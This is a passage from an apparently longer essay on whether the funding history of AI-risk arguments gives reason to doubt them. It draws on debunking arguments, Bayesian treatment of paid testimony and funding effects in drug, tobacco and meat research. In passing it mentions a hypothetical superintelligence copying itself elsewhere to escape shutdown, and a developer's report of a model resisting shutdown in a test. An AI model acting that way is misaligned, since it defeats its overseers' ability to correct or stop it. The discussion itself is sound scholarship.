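The machine could supposedly improve on itself because people designed it and it is far better at design than they are, so it should be able to design a better machine. Readers can test this inference by looking for exceptions, and there are at least two. The machine might already be close to the best that physics allows. Or people might have arrived at it without really designing it, for instance by training an enormous network until it worked, in which case further progress might not depend on a talent for design.

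Good did not state the fourth premise, the one about successors, but something like it has to be true to justify his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An example shows how much that premise assumes. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by 10 units of ability, on whatever measure, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20, no matter how many generations follow. Faster machines would approach that limit sooner but would not raise it. In general, if each gain is *r* times the previous one, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is between 0 and 1, and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more.

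So the argument depends on a ratio that Good did not estimate, and evidence that each improvement costs more effort than the last one saved would count against him. Yudkowsky treats the growth rate from this kind of reinvestment as an open problem. (Even a limited series of gains might matter a great deal, since the first machine already far surpasses people by definition.)

Good was a consultant to a defence institute while he wrote, but that changes none of this. Designing machines is still an intellectual activity, and the total still depends on the ratio. A critic who knows about his job could accept all four premises, or deny all four, without contradicting herself.

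To infer from the job that a premise is false, she would need a further claim, for instance that consultants to defence institutes are usually wrong about machines. Klement explains that such claims are hard to support because forming a belief by an unreliable method doesn't make it false. Even a magic eight-ball answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. She would have to find an "anti-reliable" method, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. One of Klement's few real-life examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. Nobody has shown that the Institute for Defense Analyses led its consultants to form mostly false beliefs.

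Good's admirers can make the reverse mistake of counting his wartime work with Turing as support for his argument. That work is a fine way to introduce him, but it doesn't increase the ratio.

### Where a reader has to trust the author

The objection works well here because the argument has only four premises and readers can inspect them. It is less useful for Good's forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a line Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. The date does not follow from the premises, so a reader in 1965 had to rely mainly on Good's feel for the subject. It would have been sensible then to ask who was paying him and whether they liked hearing that the machine was close. By 2001 this was unnecessary, because the century had ended without such a machine.

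But knowing about the money would not have told that reader which of Good's judgements to discount. In the same paper, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks, so this guess has held up far better than the date. The same institute was paying him when he made both guesses.

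Probabilities raise the same difficulty. If a researcher puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent and cannot break the figure into parts that other people can check, the figure is testimony, so the researcher's funding, friends and past record all bear on how seriously to take it. A discovery about any of these might remove the support for the figure without showing that it is wrong. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

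There is also no sharp line between checking an argument and trusting someone. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wondering whether it is right. A mathematician who seldom makes mistakes has some reason for confidence, but less if they worked under great stress or pressure to publish. Those circumstances don't make a valid step invalid, but they are a good reason to go through the proof again. The same would be true of a long argument about AI whose author had a deadline from a donor.

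### Sound reasoning from origins

Boudry thinks that the concept of the genetic fallacy is itself at fault. In his view a belief's history is irrelevant only when there is a "rock-solid independent justification" for it. Someone may have learned that there is no largest prime number while drunk, or from a Nazi, or may have money riding on it, and with the proof in hand none of that counts. Few beliefs are so secure. (A commenter under the essay objected that the origin of a claim never affects whether it is true, proof or no proof. That is correct, and Boudry's point is really about how far we should believe the claim.)

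His best example is the Ouija board. People rest their hands on a cup, the cup moves and spells out words, and they conclude that a spirit is moving it. Psychologists have found that the participants move it themselves, with muscle movements too small to notice. Strictly speaking, a spirit might still be responsible, but hardly anyone who accepts this explanation still thinks so.

That explanation is damaging because it accounts for the evidence as well as the belief. The moving cup was the reason to believe in the spirit, and the muscles explain why it moved. To damage the AI-risk argument in the same way, a funding history would have to explain the evidence for it. Money might explain why Good gave an early date, which rested on little except his judgement. But it can't explain why designing machines looks like an intellectual activity, because it looks that way even to people whom nobody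 is paying.

Klement starts with cases in which a belief's origin supports it. If someone with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because they saw it there in daylight, that origin is an excellent reason to think the belief true. Often people have to guess where a belief came from. Someone who is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens, but can't remember how they know, may reason that they probably read it in a newspaper. They infer the best explanation for their having the belief, and from that explanation they infer that the belief is true.

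People argue this way about AI too. Someone might say that the best explanation for why many researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on existential risk is that they have seen something in the technology that justifies the fear. Klement shows that a critic can fairly answer such an argument by offering a better explanation. O'Sullivan's claim that the idea spread because a rich movement gave it money and access could be such an answer, but he would have to show that it explains the signatures better than sincere expert worry does. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many of the signatories do not share the tech executives' possible self-interest. If O'Sullivan succeeded, the signatures would prove little, but the machines might still be dangerous.

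Origins also matter when people claim authority because of them. Queloz (2018), in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, mentions Catholic clergy, whose spiritual authority is supposed to come down from the Apostles in an unbroken line. A break in that line would matter by the Church's own standards. Similarly, people admired Bethe and Garwin as independent scientists, and the contracts contradicted that account of them. For Queloz, the fallacy is reasoning from irrelevant facts about an origin, and people in a dispute often disagree about which facts are relevant.

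The fallacy charge therefore covers less than the textbooks claimed. It is still a fallacy to go from "the Pentagon paid for it" to "it is false" without saying what connects the two, and Boudry agrees that no argument from origins is deductively valid. But using history to decide what to examine is not a fallacy, and Nagel himself apparently saw the value of doing so. According to *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, he noted that people had reproached the philosopher John Dewey for confusing genesis with validity, but he thought there was much to be said for Dewey's approach as a fruitful method.

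### Giving the critics the same treatment

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular objections to AI risk as numbered premises before judging them. They consider who raised an objection to be of "little or no relevance". One of the critics they cite is Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention. They don't use his position at a company that builds AI as a reason to dismiss his view.

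The objection closest to one based on funding history is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. It often appears in the press as an accusation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues restate the objection as a claim about effects. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm because it increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist.

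They then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise. They cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, as evidence against the claim about politicians. He signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They find the objection largely unsupported but allow that some distraction is possible.

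Readers can check these claims about investment and legislation whatever they think of Gebru or the executives. But the numbered premises leave out her question about whether people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers are credible. That is a fair question about anyone who wants the public to take their word for the danger.

Writing out the premises also makes it easier to see where the replies are weak. Another of the three objections is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and would have copied itself elsewhere. Their answer follows almost entirely from their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually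 every domain, including planning and persuasion. Readers who doubt that a real machine would fit that definition will find little in the reply to check, and will have to rely on somebody's judgement about what such machines would be like.

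## When does a belief's origin give a reason to doubt it?

In *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, Barker imagines a man who remembers eating a durian, an unusual tropical fruit, for breakfast. A trusted friend then tells him one of two things. In the first case, she says she watched him eat the durian, so he concludes that the breakfast caused his memory. In the second, she says she watched him take a drug that erases short-term memory and gives people vivid apparent memories of having just eaten unusual fruit. He learns where his belief came from in both cases, but only in the second should he give it up.

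Philosophers call the news about the drug a defeater because it removes the belief's justification. It is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it does this without showing the belief to be false, since he may have both taken the drug and eaten a durian. A rebutting defeater gives him a reason to think the belief is false. If the friend had sat with him all morning and seen him eat only toast, the friend's report would be a rebutting defeater.

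A funding history can almost never do more than undercut an argument. A receipt showing that the Air Force paid for a paper on runaway machines contains no information about whether machines will run away. At most, it weakens the paper as a reason to think they will, and whether it does that depends on how the money affected the paper.

### Kahane's schema

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification once people know what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

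1. Causal premise: X explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: X is a truth-insensitive process, meaning that it would have produced the same belief whether or not the claim was true.

Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Kahane calls such a process "off-track". Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is a simple example, but most real cases are forms of bias. He describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

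The causal premise is demanding, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, and this is no reason to doubt relativity. To debunk a belief, X must explain it so fully that nothing responsive to the truth helped produce it.

Some writers have speculated that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they are right about the disease, it might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had separate reasons to believe. Or it might have given him the belief, which he then kept because he looked for good reasons and found them. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the bias also determines the choice of reasons. A critic who knows only about the disease can't tell which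 of these happened without reading Marx's arguments.

The conclusion is also modest, since it concerns only one person's justification, and somebody else may believe the claim on better grounds. It doesn't justify believing the opposite either, since there may be an equally good debunking story about people who believe that. If a distorting influence explains only part of a set of beliefs, and people can roughly gauge how much, Kahane thinks they should lower their confidence in proportion.

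### Two accounts of what goes wrong

Philosophers disagree about why some origins are damaging and others harmless. Barker sorts their answers into two families, modal and explanatory.

On modal accounts, whether there is reason to doubt a belief depends on what the person would have believed if things had been different. On one version, a belief is doubtful if the person would still hold it, using the same method, even if it were false. Philosophers call such a belief insensitive. For example, the man who took the drug would remember eating a durian whether or not he had. On another version, a belief is doubtful if the person could easily have been wrong, which makes it unsafe. Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, gives the example of Johnny, who guesses that 9 + 8 = 17. He is right, but he might just as easily have guessed 18, so he doesn't know the answer.

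Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, argues that both tests rule out reasonable beliefs. His example against the sensitivity test comes from White (2010), in *You just believe that because*. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and DNA against a defendant, so it is justified in rejecting the theory that conspirators planted everything. Yet if conspirators had planted everything, the jury would have the same evidence and would still reject the theory. To challenge the safety test, Egeland imagines a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them, but to her surprise she tells the truth. The girl could easily have ended up with a false belief, but she is still justified in believing her mother.

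On explanatory accounts, a belief loses its justification when the person realises that it has no explanatory connection with the facts it is about. The drug explains the man's memory, and no durian has any part in the explanation. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2025), in *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked*, prefers this account because of cases like that of someone who grows up among neo-Nazis. Such a person might never come close to believing anything else, so their beliefs are safe in the sense of being stable. But the community explains those beliefs and the facts do not. (He adds that a defender of the modal account could get the same verdict by requiring beliefs to be sensitive as well.)

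The explanatory account needs care when applied to beliefs about the future, including those in the AI-risk argument. Someone who expects to go to work tomorrow is justified, although tomorrow's journey can't have caused today's belief. Barker discusses the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow and connects it to the present fact that a sun which has always risen will probably rise again. The same allowance has to apply to AI. No future catastrophe can explain why anyone predicted one in 1965, but if that were enough to debunk a prediction, it would debunk every forecast, including forecasts that AI will be safe. A critic has to show that the belief is also disconnected from the present facts that bear on the future, such as how machines pursue goals and how well people can specify them.

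The philosophers Korman and Locke, the main defenders of the explanatory account, now state it in a way that suits forecasts better. In Barker's summary, there is reason to doubt a person's belief if they aren't entitled to think that the facts that explain it also support it. Barker objects that whether they are entitled to think so depends on everything else they ought to believe, including whether they ought to think the belief's origin is a reason to doubt it, which the account was supposed to settle. Barker would ask instead whether the belief has an explanatory link to whatever facts make it true.

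Egeland doubts that a single test exists. He suggests starting with the reason a person actually has for the belief, which can let them down in three ways. It may be no reason at all, as when someone believes in God only because they wish it were so. It may be a good reason that other information defeats. Or, on some theories, the person may have a good reason without properly basing the belief on it. (Srinivasan warns that the principles behind debunking arguments may themselves fall to debunking.)

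If a patron paid for a conclusion and would have got it whatever the facts were, every account gives a reason to doubt the belief, so a critic of AI-risk funding can make that case before philosophers settle which account is right. Egeland's advice is still useful because two people can believe the same thing for different reasons. A funding history might give a reason for doubt to someone who trusts a think tank, but not to someone who has worked through the five steps.

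### Accidents of upbringing

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements true because of what their words mean and those true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might believe in the distinction because he went to Oxford, since going there is no reason to think the distinction sound.

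In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses his case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind. The answer can't be "always", since everybody's beliefs have causes of this kind. Ronald Dworkin thought it never should. If the reasons are good, a person can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to those reasons. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should check an atlas.

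Her main example is an experiment in which a volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell her that half the volunteers saw subliminal messages pushing them towards one reading of the data, and that all of those volunteers accepted that reading. They won't say which half she was in. It would be absurd for her to reason that, because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the half that saw no messages.

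The experimenter, like anyone, might also have been the victim of subliminal messages at some time. But he has no evidence of it, while the volunteer has evidence that the chance is about 50 percent. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they must set aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it when judging their own reliability.

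White suspected that worries about a belief's origin are really about disagreement. On this view, Cohen's trouble is only that clever people at Harvard disagreed with him. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but there would still be a problem. White also worried that if people needed independent evidence of their own reliability before trusting any belief, they would have nothing left to prove it with. Vavova avoids this by asking only that people respond to independent evidence of their unreliability when they get it.

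Her principle constrains both sides of the argument about AI. A believer can't dismiss a funding history by arguing that the danger is real and so the patron must have happened to back the right people. A critic can't use the supposed absurdity of the fear as evidence that the patron corrupted anyone. The critic needs evidence, like the experimenters' letter, that patronage probably led people astray. The mere fact that RAND employed somebody is closer to the experimenter's situation than to the volunteer's.

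Learning a belief's origin can also have smaller effects. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that a theist who learns that her faith is due to her upbringing can lose a little of her justification for it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which the discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It may still be a good reason to investigate further. Most of what historians have found about Cold War money and AI seems to fall into this category.

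### Putting numbers on a source

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober has argued that reasoning from a belief's origin can be legitimate if it concludes only that the belief is probably true or false. He imagines deciding how many people are in a room by drawing a numbered slip from an urn. The number is probably wrong, and we can say so just from knowing how he got it.

However, the draw doesn't make that number less likely to be correct. If there were a hundred equally likely numbers, the one on the slip had a 1 percent chance of being correct before the draw and has the same chance afterwards. A process that is insensitive to the truth leaves a claim's probability unchanged. In the urn case, that probability is very low because there were ninety-nine other numbers.

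The same reasoning applies to people who have been paid. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 10 percent probability of being true, and someone then asserts it. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how likely the person was to assert the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The results below use invented but reasonable figures.

| Source | Chance of this evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
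|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert asserts it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| A paid advocate asserts it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Someone asserts it against their own interest | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| A test that anyone can check supports it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |

The first figure is easiest to follow with a thousand such claims, 100 true and 900 false. The expert would assert 80 of the true ones and 180 of the false ones, so 80 of the 260 assertions, or 31 percent, are true. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *a* and *b* are the chances of seeing the evidence when the claim is true and when it is false, the new probability is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The ratio *a*/*b*, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim. It is 4 for the expert, 1 for the advocate, 10 for the person speaking against their interest and 5 for the test.

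The advocate's assertion leaves the probability of the claim at 10 percent. Someone who mistook the advocate for an independent expert would have raised it to 31 percent, and on discovering the payment should lower it back to 10, but no further. That discovery is an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would be a denial from the independent expert. If the expert always gives an opinion and this time denies the claim, the probability falls below 3 percent.

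An advocate's word counts against a claim only if the advocate is more likely to assert the claim when it is false. That does happen; a company, for example, might pay for reassuring advertisements mainly when something has gone wrong with its product. If it advertised in 30 percent of cases where the product was safe and 90 percent of cases where it wasn't, seeing the advertisement would lower a 10 percent probability that the product is safe to about 4 percent. A critic who wants funding to count against the AI-risk argument, rather than just give a reason to disregard someone's testimony, would need to show a similar pattern.

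Most sponsored researchers are presumably somewhere between the expert and the advocate. If a researcher would assert the claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 45 percent of the time when it is false, the assertion raises the claim's probability to 18 percent, so the sponsorship has weakened the testimony without making it worthless. Suspicion without proof has a similar effect. If the speaker is equally likely to be the independent expert or the advocate, the assertion raises the probability to only about 15 percent. That is well below the midpoint between 31 percent for the expert and 10 percent for the advocate, because the advocate makes such assertions more often, so hearing one makes it more likely that the speaker is the advocate.

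Testimony against interest is persuasive because people rarely give it when the claim is false. But the listener has to be right about what the speaker's interest is. Bethe and Garwin worked for weapons makers and attacked a weapon, which looks like testimony against interest. If the magazine talked them into it, as Wilson believes, their article is weaker evidence than it looks, because an editor who wanted its conclusion helped produce it.

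Funding can also matter by making experts' opinions less independent. If a listener gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, hearing one expert endorse it might raise that to 31 percent. A second expert who reached the same conclusion separately should raise it to 64 percent, but one who only repeats the first should leave it at 31. A critic who showed that a hundred worried researchers had all taken their opinion from one donor's favourite book would therefore have a good reason to count them as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. To show this, the critic would have to trace where the researchers got their opinions, because a list of their grants would not be enough.

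### When the argument is there to inspect

The test in the table raises the claim's probability to 36 percent regardless of who paid for the test, provided that anyone can check it and nobody has hidden anything. Similarly, a customer may doubt a tile seller who says her wall is four metres long, because he earns more from longer walls. Once she has measured the wall, his commission should not affect her estimate of its length.

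Reichenbach, who separated the context of discovery from the context of justification, also gave philosophers a name for this relation. The measurement "screens off" the seller, and in the same way a complete argument screens off the person who offers it. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, source) = P(claim | argument).

An expert's opinion is normally evidence because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts know those arguments and respond to them. A listener who has the arguments and can judge them no longer needs to guess from the expert's opinion that they exist. Counting the expert's authority as additional evidence would then be a mistake. For example, if the expert believes the claim only because of the test in the table, a reader who counts both the test and the expert's opinion will give the claim a probability of 69 percent, when the evidence justifies 36.

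Someone who knows only an argument's source can therefore still learn a lot from the argument itself, but once they fully understand it, knowing the source adds little.

Screening off fails when the reader sees only part of what the source knows. Suppose a sponsor runs the same test five times and reports nothing except a single success, if it gets one. It will have something to publish 97 percent of the time if the claim is true, but also 41 percent of the time if the claim is false. A reader who knew this would raise the claim's probability from 10 percent to 21 percent, not 36. With twenty attempts, the probability would rise only to 11 percent. The published result contains no errors, so checking it line by line would not reveal the problem. The reader has to know about the unpublished failures, and the sponsor's identity becomes relevant again because it helps predict whether there were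 any. How often sponsors do this has to be measured.

Pure arguments are less exposed to this because readers can see the premises and notice if one is missing, as they can with Good's. But an author may leave out a known objection, and a reader new to the subject may not think of it. Expertise also helps people judge how strong an inference is, even when it is fully spelled out. So most readers can assess only part of a long argument about AI for themselves, and the author's funding remains somewhat relevant to the rest.

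Evidence held inside a company is harder to check. If an AI developer says that its unreleased model resisted shutdown in a test, outsiders may have no way to rerun the test or learn how many other tests the developer ran. They then have to rely largely on the developer's word, whether the report is alarming or reassuring.

### Filling in the schema for military patronage

With military patronage in place of X, Kahane's schema becomes:

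1. Military patronage explains why people believe that AI could escape human control.
2. Military patronage would have produced this belief whether or not it was true.

Conclusion: their belief is unjustified.

Before defending either premise, the critic has to say whose belief is in question. Stamatiadis-Bréhier points out that a theory's history can differ from the history of one person's belief in it. In his example, the fossil-fuel industry may be behind a conspiracy theory about climate change, while a particular believer accepts it because of a dream. Similarly, a document about Good's employment in 1964 doesn't show why a researcher or a newspaper reader is worried now.

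To support the causal premise, the critic has to show that the money came before the belief, that it reached the people in question, and that it explains the belief well enough to rule out better causes. The historical evidence for all three is weak. Good had his idea before his consultancy, his work at GCHQ is almost undocumented, and Butler had no patron. Wiener's wartime work did help him see machines as having purposes, but it led him to a subject that he then reasoned about, so it looks more like Einstein's lack of musical talent than like the drug. The critic also has to deal with people who first acquired the fear in an unreliable way but have since found good reasons for it, as Marx may have done.

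O'Sullivan's version, in which RAND passed on a style of reasoning, does not require a funder to have had a view about runaway machines. The critic would instead have to show that people trained in this style would have come to fear runaway machines no matter how controllable machines really were. But RAND's own forecasters had the training in 1964 and worried about jobs, and Butler and Turing had the fear without the training. On that evidence, the training was neither enough to produce the fear nor necessary for it.

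The epistemic premise requires a mechanism, such as a patron rewarding alarming conclusions, dropping researchers who reached calm ones, or blocking the publication of inconvenient work. Stamatiadis-Bréhier's account of climate and anti-vaccine conspiracy theories describes mechanisms of this kind, such as lobbying through think tanks and public relations firms, and campaigns that pretend to come from ordinary citizens. An industry that needs the public to doubt climate science, and pays to spread that doubt, will want it whether or not the climate is warming. Critics of AI-risk funding have found nothing comparable in the Cold War archives.

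They also have to show which conclusions served the patron's interests. Early AI's sponsors liked to hear that success was near, so a listener in 1960 should have treated Simon's forecast more like a paid advocate's claim than an independent expert's. Those sponsors had no obvious use for a warning that the finished machine might refuse orders, so their money is a poor explanation for it. Military patronage is therefore a reason to discount early testimony that such machines were coming, but not early warnings that people might lose control of them.

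Treating the early warnings as testimony against interest, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would go too far. Nobody has shown that Good risked his consultancy by writing about docility, and a warning deserves no extra weight if its author had nothing to lose by making it.

A critic might answer that defence institutions also depend on fear. Cade's 1966 argument about nations racing to put machines in charge could have led the Pentagon to buy many computers. But the fear in that case is of losing a race to a rival, which is a reason to build the machine faster. To connect it with the fear that nobody could control the machine, the critic would need evidence that a sponsor encouraged the fear of losing control to profit from the fear of losing the race.

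If such evidence turned up, the testimony of people the sponsor had influenced would no longer support the claim. A reader who had relied on it would return to the probability the claim has without it, which depends on the five steps and on how AI systems behave. Testimony on the other side calls for similar care. The founders of AI had good reason to keep their military sponsors enthusiastic, so their near-silence about losing control is weak evidence that the machines are safe.

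## Can funders bend research when every researcher is honest?

Medical researchers have measured the influence of sponsors more thoroughly than anyone else, partly because they usually disclose who paid for a drug trial and each trial reaches a conclusion about a product. They have repeatedly found a funding effect, in which sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than independent studies do. This can happen without anyone faking data, so a critic could suspect a funding effect in AI-risk research without accusing any researcher of lying.

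### Drug trials

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues last updated it in 2017. It covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. These papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

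Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 percent of sponsored studies to report favourable results and 67 percent to draw favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, so some authors apparently drew more favourable conclusions than their results supported. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

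Careless methods do not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and were more likely to keep patients and doctors properly unaware of who was getting which treatment. A reader checking a sponsored trial against the usual checklist would often find nothing wrong.

These figures show only an association. Companies might sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, or test their drugs against weak competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) shows that they do both, and avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, the manufacturer Wyeth was the only funder of fourteen trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

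Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. This is much better evidence of cause than the Cochrane comparison, provided that trials of the same drugs under different sponsors are otherwise equivalent. Oostrom checked the trials' length, dosage and patients, and found no sign that sponsors had designed them to favour their own drugs. Most of the effect disappeared when she added unpublished trials, because sponsors had mainly published the trials that went well. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

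Other comparisons of similar trials have found smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's apparent benefit. But in studies of trials where the funder had probably influenced the design, analysis or reporting, benefits were exaggerated by 12 percent on average. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), a larger project by many of the same researchers, has a preliminary estimate of about 10 percent exaggeration for commercial funding, based on roughly a fifth of its data. Both results fit the idea that what a funder does in a trial matters more than whether it is listed as the funder.

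Funding bias is still disputed. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) argues that people should abandon the notion and stop treating private money as a kind of original sin. This is a fair warning against dismissing a particular trial because a company paid for it, but Oostrom's results make it hard to accept as a claim about the average trial. Apparent exceptions can also mislead. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery trials, found positive main results in 46.9 percent of industry-funded trials and 37.3 percent of unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the first figure is 1.26 times the second, almost exactly the Cochrane ratio. The comparison was too imprecise to confirm the effect or rule it out.

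### Passive smoking and meat

The effect can be much larger when researchers weigh a whole literature. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors judged the articles' quality without knowing who wrote them. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful.

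After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that only a tie to the industry predicted the "not harmful" verdict. The odds of that verdict (the number of reviews that reached it divided by the number that didn't) were 88.4 times as high for authors with ties as for authors without them. The confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is very large.

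The reviewers could all draw on much the same published research, so differences in the evidence probably don't explain their different conclusions. But the comparison can't show whether the tie or the opinion came first. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated if the author was known to have taken industry money or participated in industry-sponsored events, and a tobacco company organising a symposium would naturally invite people who already doubted the harm. Some authors doubted it without any known tie to the industry, and they wrote ten of the 39 reassuring reviews.

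A recent study of meat research has the same limitation. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified the conclusions of 500 studies of meat and health before looking at who had ties to the industry. Studies with any industry tie had 16.4 times the odds of a favourable conclusion compared with those without. They describe this as "16 times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Of the studies the industry funded, 75 percent were favourable, against 10 percent of independently funded ones, so industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to be favourable. They also counted a finding of increased nutritional value as favourable. An industry could therefore get many favourable conclusions from honest researchers by funding research on protein and leaving research on cancer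 to other funders.

### Industrial selection

In these cases a company may only have supported people who already held views convenient to it, without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using an example from heart medicine.

In the 1970s cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat preceded most heart attacks, and many thought suppressing the irregularity with drugs would save lives. They disagreed about how to test this. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and cost a lot of money. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory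 panels, and in time even researchers without industry money adopted their method.

The companies could influence the research by choosing whom to fund, without persuading anyone. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, they cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change after he began working with industry, kept his funding. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

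A sceptic could reply that the money must have influenced these researchers unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which that is impossible. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. The model then runs as follows:

1. Each researcher has a method of measuring success, which may flatter one treatment or the other. Some researchers also run more trials than others.
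2. In each round, every researcher tests the treatment they believe is better, then updates that belief by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer who fills the place learns a method from someone in the field, most probably from someone who runs many trials.
4. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough.

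The company's money only gave some researchers more data to share and more students, without changing what any researcher believed or how they interpreted a result. Even so, the field settled on the better treatment less often when the company paid, and less often still when it paid more. When all researchers used the same method, the company could not select among them, and its money did not have this effect.

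Independent money did not necessarily help. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because the company's money had helped make those researchers productive. The agency improved matters if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. In practice, that rule would be awkward to defend, since it means disregarding good papers.

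### A small case

The effect is easier to see in a simpler version with 100 labs and one funder. Half the labs use a method that produces the funder's preferred result 60 percent of the time, and the other half use a method that produces it 20 percent of the time. Every lab reports exactly what it finds. The funder renews the grants of labs that report the preferred result and closes the rest. New labs replace the closed ones, using the two methods in the same proportions as the surviving labs.

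In the first round, 30 labs using the 60 percent method and 10 using the 20 percent method report the welcome result, so 40 percent of all findings are welcome. The patron renews funding for those 40 labs. Three-quarters of them use the 60 percent method, so 45 of the 60 new labs do too. Now 75 labs use the 60 percent method and 25 use the other.

| | Labs using the 60% method | Labs using the 20% method | Welcome findings |
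|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| After one round of renewals | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 90 | 10 | 56% |

Each round triples the ratio of one kind of lab to the other, because 60 is three times 20. The share of welcome findings climbs towards 60 percent and stops there. (This case is harsher than Holman and Bruner's model, where the company adds to some researchers' work but closes nobody's lab.)

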